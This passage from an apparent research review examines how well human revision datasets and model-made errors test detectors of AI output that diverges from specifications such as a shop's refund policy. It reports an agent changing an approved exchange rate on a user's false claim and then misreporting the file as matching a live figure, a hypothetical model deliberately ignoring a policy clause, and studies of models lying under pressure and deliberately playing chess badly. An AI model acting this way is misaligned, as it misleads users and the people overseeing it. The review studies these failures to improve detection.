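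In *NewsEdits 2.0*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024) worked with two journalists and a copy editor to define 20 categories of edit, grouped into fact, style, narrative and other. Annotators with editing experience then labelled more than 9,200 pairs of sentences from news articles, using their knowledge of journalism to infer why someone had made each change. Edits that look identical can belong to different categories. For example, raising a death toll from two to five is an event update if more people have died, but a correction if the first figure was wrong.

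Wikipedia editors often attach comments to their edits, and these comments are more direct evidence of each edit's purpose. In *One Document, Many Revisions*, Rajagopal, Zhang and colleagues (2022) labelled the intentions behind revisions in full page histories. They trained one model that classified the intentions with 90% accuracy and another that described each revision in about a sentence of free text.

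Without comments, annotators have to infer an edit's purpose from the text, so Raheja and Kumar describe IteraTeR's labels as the editor's "most likely intention". Spangher and colleagues told annotators to use their intuition for one category, tonal edits.

| Dataset | Labels for wording | Labels for content | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IteraTeR | Clarity 39.9%, fluency 23.4%, coherence 9.8%, style 3.2% | Changed meaning 22.3% | 0.50 |
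| Re3-Sci | Clarity 21.8%, grammar 14.4% | Fact or evidence 45.0%, claim 15.4% | 0.78 |
| NewsEdits 2.0 | Style 24% | Narrative 58%, fact 18% | Above 0.6 |

The shares for NewsEdits 2.0 come from a classifier's labels for a much larger collection and leave out the "other" category. The agreement figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, because the one for NewsEdits 2.0 is the level that annotators had to reach in training and the other two use different measures from each other. Re3-Sci has a high share of content edits partly because 41% of its edits add or delete a whole sentence.

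### How well classifiers reproduce the labels

Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Classifiers?*, tested language models on Re3-Sci's five labels. With instructions alone, GPT-4 chose the right label for 45.5% of edits. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning raised this to 64.8%. After training on 7,478 labelled edits, a small open model, Llama 3 8B, reached 85.6%, close to the human annotators' 90.2%. The large gain from training suggests that part of the task is learning one project's conventions. Newer models might do better than GPT-4 without training, but they would still have to guess those conventions.

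Some of the accuracy may come from a shortcut. Re3-Sci's annotators never labelled an added or deleted sentence as a grammar or clarity edit, so a classifier can rule out both labels whenever one side of the pair is empty. In *Re3*, the older model Llama 2 70B labelled 78% of added and deleted sentences correctly, but only 65% of modified ones.

Results on the other datasets are weaker. The best classifiers in Spangher and colleagues' study had an F1 of 75.1 when every label counted equally, which favours common categories. The same classifiers scored 46 and 50 when every category counted equally, and only about 38 on the factual categories. Liu and Litman (2025), in *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on IteraTeR. The models' F1 on changes of meaning was between 55 and 63, compared with 54 for a much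 smaller and older model. Whether an edit changes meaning, the distinction that matters most for detecting divergences, therefore remained hard to learn from these labels.

These classifiers also start from edits someone has already marked off, as *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) points out. When a model rewrites a whole paragraph, it may be unclear where one edit ends and the next begins.

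### Edits whose purpose and effect differ

A label based on effect depends only on whether the two versions ever permit different outputs, regardless of the editor's goal. Three edits to the shop's instructions show how it can differ from a label based on intention.

Suppose the instructions include "Staff may refund faulty items, and gifts with a manager's approval." A copy-editor who finds the comma awkward moves it: "Staff may refund faulty items and gifts, with a manager's approval." Before the edit, only gifts needed approval, but now faulty items need it too. The editor meant to make a cosmetic change but changed the rule. Re3-Sci's definition of a grammar edit makes this kind of mistake easy, because it covers corrections to punctuation, tense and modality, and modality includes the difference between "may" and "must".

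An editor can also mean to change a policy but leave every requirement the same. To make the policy stricter, the manager changes the refund clause to "Refunds are given within 30 days unless the item was opened or used." If the shop sells only sealed goods, nobody can use an item without opening it, so the new words exclude no one else. If the shop started to sell umbrellas without packaging, the same edit would change the requirements, so a label by effect depends on which situations the annotator considers.

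The third edit is a clarification. The original clause doesn't specify whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery, and the manager adds "of delivery". This changes nothing for a reader who already counted from delivery, but a reader who counted from purchase will now think a customer whose parcel took a week has an extra week. The edit is material under Schuster and colleagues' definition, because the old clause left unsettled whether this customer could return the item 33 days after purchase, and the new one settles it.

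That answer assumes the old clause was ambiguous. If the rest of the policy counted from delivery, the edit would only spell out what a careful reader knew. *Re3* gives a similar example, in which authors rename their method throughout a paper. An annotator who saw only two sentences might think the authors had switched methods, while one who saw both full versions would label the change a clarity edit.

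Existing datasets also disagree about common edits. Du and colleagues told annotators to label a deleted sentence as a change to the text's structure, which counts as cosmetic. Re3-Sci's annotators gave deleted sentences only content labels or "other". Spangher and colleagues list simplification as a style edit, though they note that it may remove information. Lan and colleagues list it among the intentions that change meaning.

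These choices could make a test misleading. Suppose the shop's policy puts the exception in its own sentence, "Opened items do not qualify," and someone deletes it. Under IteraTeR's rule for deletions, a detector that flagged the loss would be counted as wrong. IteraTeR's instructions also give the change from "focus" to "exclusively focus" as an example of a more emotional tone, but in a policy, changing "Staff give refunds by card" to "Staff give refunds exclusively by card" would rule out cash.

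High agreement doesn't solve this problem, because annotators who all follow the same rule about deletions will agree. A common scheme would at least make datasets easier to compare. *UniT* (Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut, 2025) proposes one and reports higher agreement than existing schemes achieve, but the scheme's labels still describe intentions.

### Why a model's divergence is hard to label by intention

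Sceptics can argue from these differences that test results on human revisions don't transfer to model output. A person who edits a policy usually means to replace the old version and is entitled to do so. After the manager changes 30 days to 14, the new clause is the rule. A model that tells a customer "14 days" has no authority to amend the policy, so the 30-day clause still applies and the reply is wrong.

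The model also leaves no edit comment. If it refunds opened headphones, it may have overlooked the exception (a slip), taken "opened" to mean "damaged" (a misreading) or set the clause aside because the customer was upset (a deliberate departure). The customer might receive the same reply in each case, so an annotator would have little basis for labeling the intention, and a detector that relied on signs of an editor's purpose would lack them.

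The signs of an editor's intention include revision habits as well as comments. In Re3-Sci, authors tended to improve the language near the start of a paper and change the content later, and they didn't add whole sentences just to improve the language. A model may add a friendly opening sentence that doesn't change the policy, and a detector that had learned from the authors' habits could flag that sentence as a material change.

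A user's instruction to a model does not supply the missing purpose, because it describes what the user wanted, and the output may do something else. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, Claude reversed a student's comparison when asked only to correct the grammar, a change that would have been labelled "cosmetic" if the label were based on the instruction.

The difference between human editors and AI models is partly one of degree. Like a model, a Wikipedia vandal has no authority to change an article's facts, and annotators usually have to guess at a human editor's purpose too. The argument is strong against datasets whose labels depend on such guesses, but it does not apply to every use of revisions.

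### Relabelling by effect

Defenders can reply that labels based on an edit's effect don't depend on an editor's intention. VitaminC already has such labels, and the other datasets could be relabeled this way because they pair old text with new.

- In IteraTeR, annotators would mainly need to recheck the 3,064 edits with cosmetic labels, especially deleted sentences and changes of tone. The dataset includes all three original labels for each edit, so they could start with the disputed ones.
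- In Re3-Sci, about 4,200 grammar and clarity edits would need checking. Annotators could use the full papers to resolve cases like the renamed method.
- In NewsEdits 2.0, corrections and event updates would both become material. Many narrative edits would too, since they add background or analysis. Style edits would need another look because simplification can remove information.
- In Rajagopal and colleagues' dataset, annotators should label the text before they read any comment. An editor who writes "fixed punctuation" may not have noticed that the rule changed.

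The much larger sets of machine-made labels would need a new classifier. Ruan and colleagues, for example, used a model to label 94,482 edits in 1,780 papers. People who checked 348 of these found 90.5% of the intention labels correct, but that doesn't show how many labels matched the edits' effects.

Spangher and colleagues designed a procedure for another purpose that could also help with relabelling. They had GPT-4 write questions about an old sentence, then judge whether that sentence answered each question and whether the answer was consistent with the revised sentence. On 100 questions, GPT-4's agreement with human labels was above 0.74 for both judgements. Similar questions about the refund clause would reveal a shorter refund period. Annotators would also need questions based on the new sentence, or they would miss information that an edit had added.

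Labels based on an edit's effect can still be wrong. An annotator who doesn't think of the broken kettle will label the moved comma as cosmetic. But another person can correct that label by describing a situation where the two versions differ, while a dispute about the edit's purpose may be impossible to settle without asking the editor.

Relabelling also leaves the texts unchanged, so even with every label correct, a detector could still rely on shortcuts. If people add whole sentences mainly to change the content, it can treat any added sentence as a change in content. Testers would need to look separately at cases where this shortcut fails, such as an added sentence that changes nothing or a moved comma that changes a rule. These datasets also contain news, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, so their relabelled edits would mostly change claims and rarely change what a rule requires.

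### What the reason adds after detection

An editor's intention is more useful for investigating a divergence than for deciding whether there is one. Changing 30 to 3 in a clause is a material edit, and so is changing it to 14. But a manager who typed 3 by mistake will want the old clause back, while one who chose 14 deliberately will want staff to learn the new one.

The same is true of the model that refunded opened headphones. If it overlooked the exception, the shop could require a check of the order record before each payment. If it misread "opened", a clearer clause might be enough. If it deliberately ignored the clause, the shop might have to require approval for its refunds. The refund costs the same in each case, but the likely future harm differs. An oversight may be rare, a misreading can recur whenever the same wording applies, and a model that deliberately ignores one clause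 may ignore others.

A single reply seldom shows why the model broke a rule, but repeated tests can narrow down the reason. An error that appears only occasionally when the shop repeats the same request suggests a slip, and one that disappears when the shop rewords the clause suggests a misreading. If the model states the rule correctly and still breaks it, a deliberate departure is more likely, although the model may also have misunderstood the facts of the order.

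## Which kinds of error people and models make

Whatever leads a model to break a clause, a detector will catch some kinds of error more easily than others. Its overall sensitivity therefore depends on the mix of errors, as in the earlier example of covariate shift. In general, if type 1 makes up a share w₁ of the material cases and the detector catches a share s₁ of them, and so on for n types, its overall sensitivity is

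s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

A detector that catches 95% of changed numbers and 50% of dropped exceptions would catch 90.5% of all errors if 90% were changed numbers and the rest were dropped exceptions. It would catch 59% if only 20% were changed numbers.

Putting a new mix into the formula gives the right result only if every type of error in the model's output also occurs in the revisions and is equally hard to detect in both. A dropped exception, for example, is harder to spot when a model has reworded the whole paragraph than when an editor has deleted five words and changed nothing else.

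Sensitivity is also harder to estimate for rare types of error. If a test set has 300 material revisions and 10% of them drop an exception, the 50% sensitivity for dropped exceptions is based on 30 cases and has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. That uncertainty shifts the overall sensitivity by less than two points in the original mix, but by about 14 points when dropped exceptions make up 80% of the cases.

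### FRANK's categories

A tester needs counts of model errors by type to reweight a score. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) was an early attempt to provide these counts for news summaries. It defines seven categories of error, which the table applies to the refund clause.

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
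| Relation | What happens | "The shop refuses refunds within 30 days unless the item was opened." |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | "Exchanges are given within 30 days unless the item was opened." |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | "Refunds are given within 14 days unless the item was opened." |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | "Some items are sealed and some are opened. The shop refunds them within 30 days." |
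| Discourse link | How statements connect | "Refunds are given within 30 days because the item was opened." |
| Out of article | The source doesn't contain the information | "Refunds are given as store credit." |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to understand | "Refunds unless given the opened within." |

Three annotators judged each of 4,942 sentences from 2,250 summaries written by models ranging from early neural networks to BART. At least one sentence was wrong in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries.

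The mix of errors depended on both the task and the model. The most common errors were entity and coreference errors on CNN/Daily Mail, and out-of-article and entity errors on XSum. Some of the oldest models wrote a larger share of ungrammatical sentences. BART and another pre-trained model, BERTSum, made far fewer errors on CNN/Daily Mail, but a larger share of their remaining errors involved coreference and discourse links. The weights in the formula can therefore change when a developer replaces one model with another, even if the task stays the same.

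FRANK's counts are more out of date than its categories. Current models seldom write incomprehensible sentences, so the grammar category is probably close to empty, but they can still get a time period wrong or invent an offer of store credit. A more lasting problem is that FRANK has no category for omission. Pagnoni and colleagues labelled the sentences a summary contained, and a summary is allowed to leave things out. An annotator using FRANK would have to decide whether "The shop gives refunds within 30 days" gets a circumstance wrong or just doesn't mention one.

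People also found the types hard to tell apart. Their agreement, where 0 is chance, was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual but only 0.39 on the type of error, even for sentences that all three annotators considered wrong. Using a model to sort the errors doesn't remove this difficulty. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes a classifier for users' reports of tasks that AI agents had done badly. With GPT-5.5, the classifier found on average 54% of the reports that belonged to each type, and it did worse overall than with the older GPT-5.1. A tester who estimated the mix of errors this way could get the weights badly wrong.

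### Documents edited twenty times

FRANK's summaries were at most a few sentences long. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft researchers released in April 2026, measures how longer documents change when a model edits them repeatedly. It covers 52 professional domains, including program code, recipes, crystallography and music notation.

Every edit in the benchmark has an inverse. For example, a model might have to reorder a document's sections and record the original order in a separate file, then restore that order in a fresh session. A perfect model would produce a restored document equivalent to the original. For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that breaks both versions into elements, such as a recipe's ingredients and cooking steps, and scores how well the restored document preserves the original's content.

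The experiment chained ten of these round trips, for 20 edits in all, and rotated through five to ten tasks for each document. The documents were typically 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the models also received irrelevant files. A correct round trip restores the original content, so any loss is a spontaneous model error, and nobody has to label it by hand.

The researchers tested 19 models. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost or corrupted an average of about 25% of the content by the end. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. Several conditions affected how much damage it did:

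- With documents of 1,000 tokens, its final score was 91%. With 10,000 tokens, it was 60%.
- Removing the irrelevant files raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.
- In a smaller test, repeating one edit and its inverse left the score about 20 points higher than rotating through different edits did.
- Extending the test to 100 edits lowered its score to 58.7%, with no sign of levelling off.

The kind of document mattered even more. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports a loss of 19–34% overall for strong models, but less than 1% for Python code. An error rate measured on one kind of document may therefore be of little use for another.

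### Rare large losses

Average scores declined smoothly, but the scores of individual documents did not. Round trips in which the score fell by at least 10 points accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and 86% of the loss for each of the other two leading models. Between these large drops, the models often restored a document almost perfectly. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had included at least one large drop.

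A random sample of edits used to test a detector could therefore contain few of the failures that matter most. The comparison with human revisions is also less direct, because most revision pairs contain a short edit to one passage, while a single failed round trip can damage a tenth of a document or more.

The researchers also separated *deletion* (missing content) from *corruption* (content that is present but wrong). Let c be the number of elements in D′ divided by the number in D, capped at 1, and let r be the similarity score. Then

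deletion = 1 − c, and corruption = c − r.

The score a model loses can be split into deletion, which is the share of items missing, and corruption, which is the rest of the loss. If a recipe with 20 ingredients comes back with 18 and a score of 0.75, deletion is 0.10 and corruption is 0.15. Across the 38 domains where counting items made sense, deletion accounted for 70–73% of the lost score for two weak models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, and 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. A separate analysis that labelled individual failures found a smaller difference, with deletion making up 43% of failures for GPT 4o and 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus.

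Counting elements can hide omissions. If a model drops only the exception from a refund clause in a returns policy, the number of clauses stays the same and the loss counts as corruption rather than deletion. An invented clause can also offset a deleted one in the count. Stronger models may therefore drop more exceptions than the split between deletion and corruption suggests.

The score can also fail to detect another kind of omission, in which the model carries out only part of the instruction. GPT 5.4 classified 12,409 of the edits and judged 16.7% of them to be incomplete in this way. A half-finished edit is easier to reverse, so it may score higher than a full attempt.

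### Similarity scores and a judge model

Writing 52 specialised programs is laborious, so the researchers checked whether general-purpose measures could replace them. This resembles testing a detector on pairs of human revisions, because each measure compares two versions of the same document, but here a model made the changes.

The test used 9,851 pairs of document versions, chosen to cover all domains and levels of damage. About half were hard cases, in which the two versions differed in length by no more than 20%. On these, GPT 5.4's similarity ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the specialised scores, so they explained about 22% of the variance. Edit distance and word overlap had correlations of about 0.40 and explained about 16%. GPT 5.4's ratings explained about 40% on the full set, partly because a document that has lost much of its text is easy to recognize by its length.

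Edit distance and word overlap penalised changes that left the content intact, while GPT 5.4 and the embedding-based measures tended to give high ratings to documents that looked much like the original but contained serious errors. A judge that reliably detects a changed number in a single sentence might therefore miss it in a document of several thousand tokens.

These correlations don't measure sensitivity, because GPT 5.4 rated similarity from 0 to 100 and did not label each change. The specialised programs can also miss errors, and a judge that noticed a missed error would then appear to be wrong. Even so, the results suggest that a judge's accuracy on short revision pairs may not hold for whole documents.

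### Objections and newer models

Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test rather than a measure of whether models complete useful work. Products often check a model's edits or use tools built for a particular kind of file, which can prevent some damage.

A second objection concerns an experiment in which giving the models tools did not help, and GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, simonw pointed out that a model using the tools for reading and writing files still had to reproduce the whole text. That probably explains some of the result, but the models could also edit by running code, and GPT 5.4 did so about half the time.

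Newer models might make fewer errors of this kind. The version of GPT 4o that the researchers tested, which dates from 16 months before GPT 5.4, had a final score of only 14.7%. Evidence on later models comes from related tasks, and it suggests that repeated rewriting is still risky:

- *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports on models that kept and revised notes to help with later tasks. In a test of four models, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell as the revisions continued. Greater capability moved the peak but did not prevent the decline.
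- In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), an extra round of work on a program broke a test it had previously passed in about 12% of cases for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in one of the conditions studied.
- *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes how two people compared scientific abstracts with rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Both readers independently noticed missing details, changed notation and abbreviations without definitions.

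In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times in succession. On average, the notes became gradually less useful for assigning diagnosis codes but remained just as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital. This gradual decline may not contradict the sudden losses found in DELEGATE-52, whose averages also declined smoothly. Averaging over many notes could hide sudden losses in individual ones.

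The way models revise may partly explain these errors. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) argues that a model asked to reconsider an answer tends to generate a new one instead of repairing the old one. In its tests, a second attempt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.2% to 83.1%. The drop is small, but a model that regenerates text can introduce an error in a passage that needed no change, whereas a person who corrects one sentence in a policy usually leaves the others unchanged.

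### Errors that a comparison of texts can miss

Anyone who carefully compares the two documents can in principle see DELEGATE-52's errors. Other errors also depend on information outside the text, such as which of two conflicting instructions takes priority.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which users falsely told AI agents that correct work was wrong. In one, a user pasted in a line in which the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the company's records, the rate was 0.92 and only an external Treasury feed could show a later change. GPT-5.6 Sol had the rate changed anyway, then told the user that the file matched the live Treasury figure. The tests were designed to provoke such mistakes, and the model made this kind of damaging correction in 35% of its runs.

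A detector that compared the old and new files would easily find that 0.92 had become 0.88. But the files alone wouldn't show whether the change was a violation. If the records had allowed users to update the rate, the same edit would have been correct.

Applying a rule too broadly can be even harder to notice. Suppose a customer returns sealed headphones whose outer shipping box is open, and the shop's model replies, "Opened items do not qualify for a refund." The reply matches the clause almost word for word, but the model has applied the exception to sealed headphones, which it doesn't cover.

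Instructions about tone can cause another kind of error, in which asking a model for one quality also produces others that nobody wanted. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) studies such cases. Its method, TED, compares what people expect a phrase to do with what it does inside the model.

To estimate a phrase's effect, TED starts with a plain prompt x, such as "write an article about cats", and the text o that the model writes when the prompt also includes the phrase. It then calculates how the model's internal representation of the plain prompt, e(x), would have to change to make that text more likely:

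effect of the phrase = gradient of log p(o | x) with respect to e(x), averaged over 100 prompts.

Two phrases count as similar for the model if they have nearly the same effect. Three people separately judged whether asking for one quality should also produce the other. TED predicted an unwanted side effect when all three considered the link unexpected but the phrases were similar for the model.

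Jones and colleagues tested these predictions by having a model write or edit text with and without the phrase. GPT-4 then judged which version had more of the unwanted quality. When the prompt asked Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" writing, the result was more dishonest 97% of the time. When Mistral 7B edited text to be "witty", the result was more harassing 78% of the time. The editing test used 210 phrases, including 27 from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. When Mistral edited answers to promote one of these, the "value of freedom", the result was more manipulative 85% of the time.

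In one example, Llama's enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope included the claim that the telescope had found water vapour on Mars, possibly a sign of life. The article was enthusiastic, as instructed, and nothing in the instruction contradicted the claim. Comparing the article with a plain version might have revealed the added claim, but in ordinary use there often isn't one.

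These percentages don't show how often such errors happen in normal use. TED selected pairs of phrases that were likely to produce side effects, and GPT-4 judged only which version was worse, so a slightly more dishonest article counted the same as a thoroughly dishonest one. GPT-4's judgments were fairly reliable: when three annotators agreed, it matched them 97% of the time. But the two models tested were small and are now old, and newer models may respond differently to the same words.

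### What mined revisions cover

People often revise a text because the facts have changed or because they have found a mistake. An editor who raises a car's total sales figure may be replacing a number that was correct when written. Revisions are therefore a good source of changed quantities but a poor source of the errors models make when applying a rule.

The table gives a rough assessment of how well existing collections of human revisions cover different model errors. "Count" means someone counted a closely related kind of edit. "Reasoning" means the assessment is a judgment based on what the collections contain.

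| Type of error | Example | Coverage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 14 days instead of 30 | Well | Count: 48 of 100 sampled VitaminC claims concerned quantities |
| Omission of a sentence | The rule about opened items is missing | Well, but some labels are unreliable | Count: 41% of Re3-Sci's edits add or delete a sentence |
| Invention | The policy now promises store credit | Well as added text | Count: the same 41%; the likeness to a model's inventions is reasoning |
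| Wrong name or thing | Exchanges instead of refunds | Probably well | Reasoning |
| Dropped exception | "Unless the item was opened" is missing | Thinly | Reasoning |
| Over-broad application | Refusing sealed headphones because the shipping box is open | Not at all | Reasoning |
| Wrong priority between rules | Following a user's claim over the company's records | Not at all | Reasoning |
| Unwanted quality | An "enthusiastic" reply that promises a refund the same day | Not at all | Reasoning |

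Dropped exceptions get a low rating because encyclopedia articles, news stories and scientific papers contain few rules. Their revisions do include similar edits, such as deleting "in most countries" from a general statement, but none of the collections reports how many. Counting these deletions would be a fairly easy way to check the rating.

Over-broad application and wrong priority get the lowest rating because a revision pair contains no case where someone has applied the rule. An editor may widen a clause or change which of two rules takes priority, but the resulting pair only tests whether a detector flags the change in the rule.

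Reweighting can at best give a range for a detector's overall sensitivity when revisions don't cover some types of error. Suppose the last three types in the table make up 30% of the material errors in the shop's replies, and a detector catches 90% of the other errors. Its overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 63%, if it misses all errors of those three types, to 93%, if it catches them all. More revisions of the same kind would not narrow that range.

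## Combining mined revisions with divergences made by models

Examples of models' own errors could narrow that range, because they include types of error that revisions lack. This suggests a position between those of the defenders and the sceptics. On this view, revisions supply many realistic edits, divergences made by models are the kind that detectors need to judge, and neither source is enough by itself. VitaminC already mixes ordinary Wikipedia edits with edits made on request, but people wrote both kinds.

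Most published methods for combining mined revisions with model-made divergences are designed for training detectors rather than testing them. It is therefore unclear whether a detector's score on such a mixture predicts how well it detects errors that models make spontaneously.

### Rule-made bugs followed by real ones

The clearest gain from combining sources comes from bug detection. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) studied detectors that flag functions (self-contained pieces of a program) containing a particular kind of mistake. Earlier detectors, trained on bugs that a script inserted into correct code, were over 90% accurate on new bugs inserted the same way, but fewer than 10% of their warnings about real projects were right.

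He and colleagues separated two causes of this failure. They trained a classifier to find *variable misuse*, in which code uses one variable where it needs another. The classifier was nearly perfect on new rule-made bugs. On real bugs, its precision fell by 7% and its sensitivity by 56%. When they also added enough correct code to make bugs as rare as in practice, precision dropped to 3%. The classifier missed real bugs because they differed from the rule-made ones, and nearly all its warnings were false because real bugs are rare.

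Their remedy was to train in two phases:

1. They inserted a bug into each of about 150,000 functions and trained a small language model for code on the correct and buggy versions.
2. They searched projects' edit histories for changes that had corrected a bug of the same type. They then trained the model again on these real bugs and a much larger number of functions with no known bug. For variable misuse, this second set had 626 real bugs and 118,888 other functions.

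The table shows results on real bugs from other projects, at a realistic base rate. A wrong operator is a mistake such as testing for "less than" where the correct test is "at most".

| Training data | Variable misuse: precision | Variable misuse: sensitivity | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made bugs only | 3% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
| Real bugs only | None flagged | 0% | 48% | 26% |
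| Both in one phase | 6% | 24% | 13% | 42% |
| Rule-made bugs, then rare rule-made bugs | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Rule-made bugs, then rare real bugs | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

For variable misuse, the detector trained only on rule-made bugs flagged about 3,470 functions to find 119 of the 336 bugs. After both phases, it flagged 71 functions and found 46 bugs. Precision therefore rose but sensitivity fell, although the two-phase detector did three to four times better on a measure that covers all thresholds. Training on rule-made and real bugs together in one phase achieved little, probably because the rule-made bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to one.

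In this study the human revisions were the realistic part of the mixture, because programmers had made the bugs. For model output, the realistic part would be labelled spontaneous divergences, which would form the small second set after a large first set of human revisions. Nobody appears to have tried this. If 2% of outputs contained a material divergence, collecting 626 of them for the second set would mean reading about 31,000 outputs.

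The study also shows how unreliable labels in mined edits can mislead a detector. He and colleagues ran their detectors on current open-source projects and read 100 of the warnings about wrong operators. Only six concerned real bugs, while 80 concerned poor style, which the detector had learned to flag because programmers had corrected similar style problems in the edit histories. A detector trained on unchecked edits to a returns policy could likewise learn to flag clumsy wording.

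### Plausible errors and edited requirements

An older method from summarization research uses a model to write the errors. In *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2022) hid names and other noun phrases in news articles and their human-written summaries, then trained BART to restore each summary from what remained. When they gave it new articles and summaries with the same kinds of gap, it filled the gaps with plausible phrases, many of them wrong. They trained a classifier using these summaries as inconsistent examples and the originals as consistent ones.

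In one original summary, the football coach Guus Hiddink was in charge of Chelsea until the end of the season. In BART's version, he was in charge of "the country". When BART was given the summary without any of the article, he became President of Russia, an error so obvious that a detector would learn little from it.

The classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 73.9% on four sets of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, compared with 68.2% for one trained on FactCC's rule-generated errors. More than half of that gain came from one of the four sets. The classifier did no better on XSum summaries (60.9% against 61.2%). Some of the method's labels are also wrong, because BART sometimes guesses correctly and the resulting faithful summary still counts as inconsistent.

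Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, created errors by changing what a response was required to contain while leaving the model's text as written. Their chatbot received a list of arguments for and against a proposal and had to present all of them and no others. To create an omission, the team took a correct response and added an argument to the list. To create an invention, they removed from the list an argument that the response contained.

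They trained classifiers on 503 examples, some correct and the rest with errors made this way. The table gives the classifiers' AUC on several kinds of test error.

| Errors in the test | Invented arguments | Omitted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Made by editing the list | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Made by editing the list, with its arguments reworded | 0.977 | 0.993 |
| Spontaneous, affecting a whole argument | 0.953 | 0.905 |
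| Spontaneous, partial or unclear | 0.851 | 0.756 |

This is much better transfer to spontaneous errors than Goyal and Durrett found in summarization. That may be because the detector was trained on text from the same model it later checked, and because the edited lists produced the same two kinds of error that the model made by itself. But the results were worse for partial errors, such as dropping half an argument or turning "consensus" into "unanimity". On partial omissions, counting shared words (AUC 0.834) worked better than the classifier. Losing the exception from the refund clause is a partial omission, so the shop could not assume that a detector trained like this would detect it.

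Adding 70 examples with spontaneous errors to the training data had mixed effects. The AUC rose from 0.905 to 0.956 for whole omitted arguments, but fell from 0.953 to 0.920 for whole invented arguments and from 0.756 to 0.640 for partial omissions. With so few examples, some of these changes may be due to chance.

The shop could use the method for testing. It could take a correct, model-written summary of its returns policy and add a new rule about gift cards to the policy. The summary would then omit that rule, even though no one asked the model to make a mistake.

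### Separate test sets in OptArgus

A tester can keep cases from different sources in separate tests instead of mixing them in one. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *OptArgus* for models that turn a description of a planning problem into equations and a program to solve them. The description is the specification, and the equations and program are the derived texts. In one typical error, a rule that requires exactly two of something becomes one that allows at most two.

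Li and colleagues built three test sets: correct solutions that experts had checked, solutions with a single inserted error each, and ordinary output from 13 models, which experts labelled in full. They compared a single prompted model with OptArgus, which divides the checking among several specialised prompts.

| Test set | Cases | Measure | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 484 | Share with no false alarm | 48% | 85% |
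| Inserted errors | 1,266 | Share where the top finding names the right broad type | 72% | 77% |
| Ordinary model output | 6,292 | F1 for finding any error | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Separate results show that OptArgus mainly reduced false alarms and was only slightly better at identifying inserted errors, which a single score for all 8,042 cases would have hidden. Results by error type matter for the same reason. In the ordinary output, experts found 1,126 solutions with errors in the variables but only 92 with errors in the objective (the quantity to maximize or minimize), so an overall score barely reflects performance on objective errors.

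However, each set has its own measure, so the study can't show how well a detector's score on inserted errors predicts its score on spontaneous errors. Testing that would require the same measures throughout. The correct solutions were reference answers rather than ordinary model output, and a detector might raise more false alarms on a model's correct but unusual solutions.

### Lie detectors trained on models' own lies

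Detectors trained on examples written by models can still fail to generalize. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and research programmes linked to it, trained detectors on lies that models had told. They asked a model a question in a neutral setting to record what it believed, then asked again under pressure, for example after telling it to protect a client's reputation. If the answers conflicted, the second might be a lie. GPT-5 reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

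The team collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. They trained Gemma 3 models on half of the types of lie and tested them on every type. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training. On the other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without training.

Combining more datasets did not help. A detector trained on one kind of lie transferred mainly to lies that looked similar. For example, training on cases where a model denied being able to make pictures from text characters helped with cases where it deliberately played chess badly, but training on false statements of fact did not help with role-play. Larger models given only a prompt often did better than the trained detectors, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99.

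These detectors had to judge whether a model believed what it wrote, which the text may not reveal, rather than compare an output with a specification. Hopkins and colleagues also suspect that some of the labelled lies were confusion or changes of belief. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a detector would find a dropped exception, but it counts against the idea that a large and varied collection of model-made errors will prepare a detector for types of error that the collection lacks.

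If a strong model with a good prompt beats a small trained detector, there is less reason to train on a mix of mined revisions and model-made divergences. Testing the prompted model would still require that mix.

### Inserted errors that match a model's own

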